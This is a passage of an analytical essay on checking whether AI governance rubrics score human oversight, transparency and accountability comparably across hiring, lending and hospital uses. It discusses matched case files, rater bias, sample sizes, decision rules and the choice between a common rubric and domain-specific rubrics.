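The researchers write 18 fictional case files, each describing how an organization governs its AI system, including who reviews outputs, how much training the reviewers have had and how often they override the system. They then make three versions of each file, in which the system ranks job applicants, assesses loan applications or marks suspicious areas on chest scans. Everything else stays the same, so if the hiring reviewer checks 40 outputs an hour, the radiologist does too.

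Each rater reads only one version of each file, for a total of six files per domain. Someone who read all three versions would notice the repetition and might score them equally just to be consistent. The researchers rotate the versions so that two clinicians, two lawyers and two bank examiners score each one.

The average scores might look like this:

| Raters | Hiring version | Lending version | Hospital version |
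|---|---|---|---|
| Employment lawyers | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Bank examiners | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Clinicians | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

In each column, clinicians are the most lenient and bank examiners the strictest. In each row, the group takes 0.4 points off when the same evidence comes from a hospital. If each group had scored only its own domain, hiring and hospitals would both have averaged 2.1, because the clinicians' leniency would have offset the 0.4-point deduction for hospitals. Lending would have averaged 1.9, even though no group scored lending lower than hiring.

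Six of the files should fall near the boundary between a 0 and a 1, six between a 1 and a 2, and six between a 2 and a 3, because clear cases reveal little about where a rater draws the line. The range of files also lets researchers check the loadings. If scores rise by 0.8 points from one boundary to the next in the hiring versions but by only 0.4 in the lending versions, raters are giving lenders less credit for the same improvement.

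Matched files can't show whether the evidence is equally informative in real organizations. An override log that staff keep by choice and one that the law requires could look identical in a case file. To find out how informative such evidence is, researchers have to test real systems, for example by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

### When the same evidence should earn a lower score

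The main objection to matched files is that identical evidence may be less adequate in a hospital than in hiring. A reviewer who checks 40 outputs an hour may have enough time for job applications but not for chest scans. A lower score for the hospital version would then be correct, not a sign of rater bias.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the oversight score is meant to measure. If it measures what people do to check a system, the same evidence should earn the same score, and the hospital's greater need should affect the pass mark instead. But if it measures whether the checks are good enough for the use, the versions should often get different scores. Many anchors leave this unclear by using words such as "adequate" or "sufficient".

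When a rubric measures adequacy, a panel should decide what each domain requires before anyone scores the files. The panel might have nine experts, three from each domain, who take no part in the scoring. They first write down their requirements, such as the most scans a radiologist can properly check in an hour. Each expert then independently applies these requirements to every version of every file, and the median of their ratings becomes the expected score.

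Suppose the panel expects the hospital versions to score 0.3 points lower than the hiring versions on average, and the raters score them 0.4 lower. The study should test the remaining 0.1, which the panel's expectation doesn't explain. The panel will also expect no difference on some indicators, such as whether the organization has named someone responsible for the system, and a gap on those is much harder to justify.

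The panel could share the raters' prejudices. If its members demand more of hospitals out of habit, the researchers would mistake a bias for a justified difference. They can reduce this risk by asking the panel for reasons that others can check, such as how long a proper review takes or whether patients can recover from an error. If the experts still disagree widely about an indicator, the researchers have no standard for judging it and should report the raw difference without calling it biased or justified. The panel members still make a value judgment, but they commit to it before they know which companies will benefit.

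### How V-Dem links experts on different countries

V-Dem, the project that measures democracy from experts' ratings, has dealt with a similar problem for years. Most of its experts rate only the country they know, just as most auditors know only one domain. V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for each question in each country. For example, experts rate freedom from political killings on a scale from 0 to 4.

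*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts may use the words on the scale differently, so that one person's "somewhat" is another's "mostly". Five experts who all give a score of 3 may still disagree about the facts. The model therefore estimates where each expert draws the line between levels and how much random error each one makes. It then gives more weight to the more reliable experts.

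Experts on the same country usually rate the same long run of years, so it is easy to compare their standards. Comparing experts on different countries is harder, and V-Dem creates links in two main ways:

- Bridge coders rate a second country over a long period. V-Dem has about 600 of them, or 12% of its experts, and they rate 2.5 countries on average.
- Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary countries that any expert can rate. In the first round, V-Dem sent 116 vignettes to 599 experts from 94 countries. It now has them for nearly all the questions its experts answer.

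Pemstein and colleagues designed their vignettes to fall near the boundaries between levels, which supports the choice of borderline case files. The vignettes also show that case files need testing. V-Dem checks the results after each round and rewrites vignettes that experts put in inconsistent orders. In 2018 it replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about 20% of the total.

V-Dem reports that even its extensive bridge coding is "not sufficient to fully solve cross-national comparability issues". In an earlier version of the model, estimates for some northern European countries drifted toward the middle of the scale despite perfect scores from every expert, because too little connected those countries to others. V-Dem now starts from each country's average raw score, in effect assuming that experts everywhere use the scale the same way, and adjusts when the data show otherwise. Pemstein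 and colleagues admit that this won't correct differences in standards where the links between countries are sparse. In the rubric study, every rater scores the shared systems and the case files, so the study doesn't have to rely on such an assumption.

V-Dem's vignettes name no country, so they can show that one expert is stricter than another but not that an expert holds different countries to different standards. Pemstein and colleagues say their model largely leaves out that possibility. The matched files name the domain to test whether raters hold different domains to different standards. V-Dem has also found that experts tend to be harsher on their own countries, so the rubric study should check whether clinicians are harsher on hospitals than other raters are.

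### Agreement first, then method effects, then invariance

The researchers should first calculate agreement between raters separately for each domain, using the scores raters gave before discussing them. Disagreement within a domain would make any comparison between domains unreliable.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for scoring governments' AI policies on 25 criteria. Evaluators would score independently and calculate their agreement before discussing their differences, and they would keep the original scores on record. They would give a score of 1 when a documented search found no provision, and "not scorable" when they couldn't tell. The rubric study should copy this distinction, or domains with more confidential files will look badly governed. Prabhakar and colleagues have yet to test their framework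 with several evaluators.

The raters also need to be independent. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (Meng, 2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha values from 0.93 to 1.00, but its "raters" were strict, moderate and loose versions of one set of automated rules. If the study uses AI models as raters, it should estimate their severity too. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva (2026) fitted many-facet models to nine AI models' ratings of hate speech and found that the AI models differed systematically from people in severity and in how they used the scale.

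Next come method effects, because a general impression of each company could make all the indicators look consistent and so help a bad rubric pass an invariance test. A small multitrait-multimethod matrix can compare the document scores with practical tests on the 60 systems:

| Dimension | Practical test |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Transparency | Whether explanations match the system's behavior |
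| Accountability | Share of trial appeals that get a proper review |

The researchers should subtract each domain's average from its scores before calculating correlations. Otherwise, if hospitals scored higher on everything, pooling the domains would make unrelated dimensions look connected.

Finally, the researchers look for differences between domains. Twenty systems per domain are far too few for the usual factor models, so they can use the case files to test whether the stated use changes each indicator's score, and whether better evidence raises scores at the same rate in each domain.

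Researchers can then compare document scores for real systems whose reviewers catch the same share of planted errors. This comparison is fair only if the errors are equally hard to spot across domains. Independent specialists in each domain could look for the errors first, and the researchers could keep the ones that a similar share of specialists catch in each domain.

### How many raters and systems

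The size of the case-file study depends on random error and on how much raters differ in their reactions to a domain. Suppose the random error in one score has a standard deviation of 0.6. Each rater scores six files per domain, so a rater's average difference between two domains has an error variance of 2 × 0.6² / 6 = 0.12. If raters' real reactions also vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, that adds 0.09. With 18 raters, the standard error of the average difference is

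$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 + 0.09}{18}} \approx 0.11$$

The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 times this amount, or about 0.30 points. A pilot should replace the assumed standard deviations with measured ones.

Comparisons of real systems across domains are much less precise. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 within each domain, 20 systems per domain are enough to detect only average differences of about 0.8 points or more, which is over a quarter of the scale. The study is therefore much better at testing the rubric than at finding which domain has the best oversight.

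Estimates of agreement will also be rough. If two raters give the same score to 16 of 20 systems, and they would match on 35% by chance, kappa is 0.69, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to nearly 1. The case files reduce this uncertainty because six raters score every version.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) gives a much larger figure, about 500 cases per domain, for a proposed standardized scoring system in clinical, lending and legal work. Those cases are individual exchanges between a professional and an AI tool, which an institution can collect automatically. The calculation is also for testing whether a short standardized record predicts poor AI advice nearly as well as the full conversation does. For both reasons, the figure can't be used to decide how many companies a governance study needs.

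The proposal sets a good example by fixing its thresholds in advance. It requires a weighted kappa of at least 0.61 between the AI scoring model and human experts, reported separately by domain, and an intraclass correlation of at least 0.75 when the model scores the same cases twice. In a first trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored treatment plans for 19 invented rheumatology patients. The intraclass correlations were 0.83 for agreement with medical policy and 0.77 for support from evidence. These results show that the model scores consistently, but not that human experts would agree with its scores. Nobody has yet tested whether the method works in lending or law.

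The trial also showed that a reliable score can favor a certain kind of documentation. The model rated the specialist doctors' plans lower than GPT-4's for support from evidence (1.95 versus 2.11 out of 3). Tempest-Walters attributes the gap partly to the doctors' brief explanations and partly to their use of evidence from outside the guideline the model had to consult.

### Rules and records

The researchers should publish their decision rules before they collect any scores. Otherwise a publisher with a disappointing result could loosen the standard, and a critic could tighten it. The following rules would suit this study:

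| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa is below 0.61 in any domain | Revise the anchors and repeat the study before comparing domains |
| Document scores correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of the same dimension | Don't interpret the dimensions separately |
| The 95% interval for the unexplained case-file difference lies within ±0.4 points | Accept that raters treat the two domains alike |
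| The whole interval lies outside ±0.4 | Don't use a common pass mark |
| The interval crosses either limit | Call the result undecided and recruit more raters |

The limit of 0.4 is a judgment about how much unfairness is tolerable. With the loading of 0.8 from earlier examples, it corresponds to half a level of real oversight. Using an interval prevents a rubric from passing just because the study was too small to find a problem. If raters treat two domains alike, a study with 18 raters has about a 92% chance of showing it. With a stricter limit of 0.3, that chance falls to about 59%, and reaching 85% would take 27 raters.

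The same limit of 0.4 should apply when comparing real systems with equal results on planted errors, but with 20 systems per domain that comparison will usually be inconclusive. Even if planted errors measured oversight perfectly and the rubric had no bias, the chance of an interval within ±0.4 would be only about 12%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 48 systems per domain, or 144 in total. The smaller study can detect a large bias in how the rubric works on real systems, but it can rarely rule one out. A publisher whose rubric passed only the case-file test could claim that raters treat the three domains alike, but not that a score of 2 means the same amount of real oversight in each.

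The researchers should publish every rater's original scores, along with the rater's profession and estimated severity, so that others can repeat the analysis. V-Dem publishes individual experts' ratings and reliability scores for 273 indicators (*Download the data*, 2026), while keeping the experts anonymous. But the political scientist Seraphine Maerz criticizes V-Dem because its experts don't record the facts behind their scores. Raters in the rubric study should therefore cite the passage that supports each score, as Prabhakar and colleagues recommend, and add a sentence explaining their choice.

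The case files are harder to publish. Readers need to see them to judge whether the versions match, but once they are public, companies can write their policies to resemble the files that scored well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes how secure testing programs publish their specifications and evidence of validity but keep the live questions secret. The researchers could let an independent reviewer inspect all the files, then release half with their results and keep the rest for the next study.

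## One rubric for every domain, or several

If a rubric fails a comparability test, its publisher has to decide whether to repair it or replace it with a separate rubric for each domain. The choice depends partly on who needs to compare systems across domains and why.

### The case for one rubric

The usual argument for a single rubric is that buyers and regulators must compare systems. Comparisons across domains matter to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, or to a hospital group that buys both hiring tools and chest-scan tools. They matter less to an employer choosing between hiring tools, which has no use for a chest-scan tool's oversight score. A rubric written for hiring would serve that employer at least as well.

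Supporters of domain-specific rubrics can reply that needing to compare domains doesn't make the comparison valid. In the earlier example, hiring and hospital systems with equal oversight scored 2.2 and 3.0. A regulator who trusted those scores would inspect the employers but not the hospitals.

Another argument for a single rubric is that some duties hold everywhere. Any organization that uses an AI system should be able to name who answers for its mistakes. This is a good reason to include accountability in every rubric, but a weaker reason to use the same anchors, because the relevant evidence can differ between domains. For example, a rejected job applicant needs a way to appeal, while a pedestrian hit by a car needs a record of what its software did.

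Separate schemes may also let companies shop for the easiest one. If a firm's software screened both tenants and job applicants, the firm could get it assessed under the more lenient rubric and advertise the grade in both markets. A whole industry can similarly lobby for different rules. In 2026 the EU removed machinery from the part of its AI Act that places strict requirements directly on high-risk systems. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, write for the European Trade Union Confederation that the change followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which currently has none specific to AI. To illustrate the risk, Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a worker, so the emergency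 brake never engages.

The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and lists "No overlapping rules for machinery product safety" among the results. Ståhl and Romani reply that the Act already had ways to prevent duplication. They accept that manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but point out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

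The AI Act is a law, not a scoring scheme, and the replacement rules may be just as strict. But the episode illustrates how, when a rubric is split, the general version could stop applying before the domain version is ready. A publisher can avoid this by keeping the general version in force until then. A regulator can also prevent much of the shopping by assigning each system a rubric based on what the system does.

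### The case for domain rubrics

Supporters of domain-specific rubrics argue that the same anchor can measure different things in different domains. For fairness, Rismani and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. In hiring, a lower ratio is a reasonable warning sign. But suppose 10 in 1,000 patients in one group have a tumor, compared with 20 in 1,000 in another. A perfect scan tool would flag the first group half as often as the second and fail the rule. A tool that missed eight of the second group's 20 tumors but made no other errors would pass.

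The appropriate form of human oversight also depends on the task. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), on recruiting, distinguishes people who influence every decision, as is common in health informatics, from people who monitor a system and step in only when needed, as with industrial robots. *Keeping an Eye on AI* uses the example of a hiring system that scores applicants' recorded interviews from 0 to 100, where the main risk is that it scores some applicants or groups below their real suitability. A recruiter who reviewed interviews one at a time could easily miss discrimination against a group, because the pattern appears only across many scores. A radiologist, by contrast, can catch a tumor the system missed by checking a single scan. A rubric anchor that rewards case-by-case review therefore gives the recruiter credit for a check that doesn't address the main risk.

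Supporters of a single rubric can best reply that designers can write anchors about results instead of procedures. An anchor could be based on whether reviewers catch the errors that matter most in a given use, with examples for each domain to explain what those errors are. If one domain needs more oversight, a regulator can set a higher pass mark there without changing the scale. This works as long as the examples don't become so different that raters are in effect using separate rubrics.

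### A trial on a driver-assistance system

The general questions in the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI can be applied to a specific driving system. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* applied the list to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes automatically for pedestrians, as if a fictional supplier were developing the system for a carmaker. Two team members drafted the assessment, two more refined it with attention to ethics, and four others checked it from an industrial perspective.

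The team found most of the list applicable, including all the questions on technical robustness, safety, privacy and data governance. It set aside the questions on accessibility and on communicating with users, because the carmaker designs what the driver sees and hears. It also set aside all the questions on society and the environment as too broad for a supplier of one component. The list included a question about the company's definition of fairness but no suggested definitions, so the team had to write one for the fictional company. Companies in two sectors could therefore both answer that question fully while using different definitions of fairness.

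Some of the exclusions are debatable. The team considered a question about redress inapplicable because the driver remains responsible for the car, but a pedestrian whom the software failed to detect might still need redress. If companies can remove such questions from their own assessments, they can effectively choose an easier standard within a single rubric.

SMIRK would also get a 0 on the invented oversight indicator from the start, because nobody can stop an output before it takes effect. It acts when a collision is less than four seconds away, without asking the driver for approval, and has no procedure for aborting a decision. This design is sensible, since waiting for approval would defeat the purpose of an emergency brake. Two planned versions of SMIRK would both get a 0, even though one has no network connection and the other sends its images, radar data and decisions to the supplier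 so engineers can investigate mistakes.

The team recommended domain-specific versions of the list. As a first step, groups of ethicists and engineers from fields such as medicine, finance and cars would add examples to the existing list. Adding examples is a much smaller change than writing separate rubrics. The trial is good evidence that some questions fit a braking system poorly, but only indirect evidence about comparability across domains, because the team assessed one prototype and gave no scores.

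Domain standards can fit AI poorly too. The same team notes that the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, prescribes reviewing and thoroughly testing code. These methods don't suit a neural network, which learns its behavior from data. A publisher that hands its rubric over to domain experts may lose knowledge of AI while gaining knowledge of the domain.

### What happened when a safety standard branched out

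The SMIRK team takes as its model for domain versions IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping a machine before it injures someone. Its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2010), describes helping individual sectors write their own standards as a major objective, and also offers the general standard to sectors that have none. According to the IEC's guide to the standard (IEC, 2004), sector standards use the sector's terminology and take account of its practices, but usually rely on IEC 61508 for the detailed design of subsystems. A company that makes sensors can use the general standard to supply many sectors.

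*Towards a Cross-domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems* (Zeller, Höfig and Rothfelder, 2021) draws on standards for aircraft, cars, railways, medical devices and other fields to outline an eight-step process. More than half of the steps are generic, but the domains define severity and likelihood differently, so they also set different thresholds for acceptable risk.

The levels don't correspond exactly either, so branching from a common standard can preserve a shared method but doesn't guarantee a shared scale. IEC 61508 has four safety levels, with 4 the strictest, while the car standard's levels run from A to D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) matches D with level 4, at roughly one failure per 100 million hours. Some engineers match D with level 3, because level 4 requires a design that keeps working after a fault and D does not. In aviation, the strictest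 level allows only about one failure per billion hours. Engineers can at least debate these conversions in failures per hour, but governance rubrics have no such unit.

AI governance is starting to branch in the same way. According to Taft's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a partnership led by the US Treasury adapted NIST's general framework for financial firms in February 2026. The US Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* says the partnership also produced a shared lexicon of AI terms. The new framework has 230 control objectives, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. If hospitals adopted their own version, common definitions would help people compare the two documents, but the share of objectives a bank met would be of little use for comparing it with a hospital. Taft also reports that executives from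 more than 100 financial institutions took part. They know how banks work but also have an interest in requirements that banks can easily meet.

### Scoring a deployment instead of a model

Both sides can be wrong about what to score. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that nobody can infer from tests of a model alone whether it will serve its users well in a particular deployment. They write

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

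where B is the behavior of the deployed system and M is the model. S is everything built around the model, such as instructions, tools and the user interface, and C is the context, including the users, the task and the arrangements for oversight. Their example is two clinical systems that use an identical model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other first has the model ask about the patient's history, current medications and allergies. Any test of the model alone must give both systems the same result, although the second is more careful.

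This is a strong argument against grading a general-purpose model once and reusing the grade in banks and hospitals. It does not support separate rubrics for each domain, because both systems in the example are clinical. Scoring only the model with a hospital rubric would not reveal the difference between them, but scoring each deployment with a general rubric could.

One objection to scoring every deployment is that it is expensive and makes comparisons harder. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that current practice often "privileges comparability over validity", and suggest using the same setup for each model being compared. But in their test, an instruction to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score and left GPT-4o's unchanged, so the two models could score nearly the same or far apart depending on which setup evaluators chose.

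### Remedies after a failed test

A failed test doesn't always require separate rubrics. The main remedies preserve different comparisons:

| Remedy | What readers can still compare across domains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the anchors | Everything, if the new version passes | Another study, and a break with older scores |
| Drop the failing indicators | Scores on the remaining indicators | The rubric covers less |
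| Let the failing indicators differ in the statistical model | Average levels in each domain | The published scores remain biased |
| Keep a common core and add domain modules | Core scores | Somebody must write and update every module |
| Set pass marks by domain | Passes and fails, if random error is similar | Setting the marks takes evidence from outside the rubric |
| Publish a profile without a total | Any dimension that passed the test | Buyers have to weigh the dimensions themselves |

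Rewriting is the best remedy when the wording is at fault. For oversight, an anchor could be based on whether people who can correct the system find its errors in time to prevent serious harm or a repeat. Unlike the original anchor, this would distinguish the two versions of SMIRK, and it also makes sense for recruiters and radiologists. Repeating the case-file part of the study outlined earlier would take 324 ratings, since 18 raters each score 18 files. The publisher would also have to rescore some old cases to find out how the new scores relate to the old ones.

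Dropping indicators takes less work, but a rubric with 20 indicators keeps only eight if a different four fail in each of three domains. Partial invariance lets researchers keep the faulty indicators by allowing them to differ between domains in the model, but this doesn't help a buyer who reads the published score.

A common core with domain modules would keep those eight indicators in the core and put each domain's other eight or more in a module. The publisher should report the two scores separately, or a good module score could hide a poor core score. It should also test the core, because indicators with the same heading can have different content in different domains. Zeller and colleagues, for example, count writing a "safety concept" as a generic step but note that its required content may differ between domains. This approach suits a regulator who needs a few comparisons across domains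 and buyers who need detail within one domain.

Setting a different pass mark for each domain can correct a biased scale, but it can also express a policy, and publishers should distinguish the two. In the earlier example, a mark of 3.3 in hospitals required the same oversight as 2.5 in hiring. A regulator who wanted hospitals to have half a level more oversight would set their mark at 3.7. That is 1.2 points above the hiring mark, with 0.8 correcting the scale and 0.4 requiring more oversight. Mistakes in the marks also matter more in some domains. An error of 0.1 points changes the oversight needed to pass by an eighth of a level in hiring but by a quarter of a level in lending, where scores rise half as fast. Publishers will find little guidance on where to set the marks. Only 213 of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues reviewed came with an explicit criterion for interpreting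 the result.

Publishing a profile prevents a high score on one dimension from hiding a low score on another, but it doesn't fix a dimension that failed the test, and readers may still average the scores. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a profile state which deployed configurations its evidence supports. A governance rubric could do the same for domains. For instance, a note beside the oversight score could explain that readers can use it to compare systems within a single domain, such as hiring, lending or hospitals, but not across domains.
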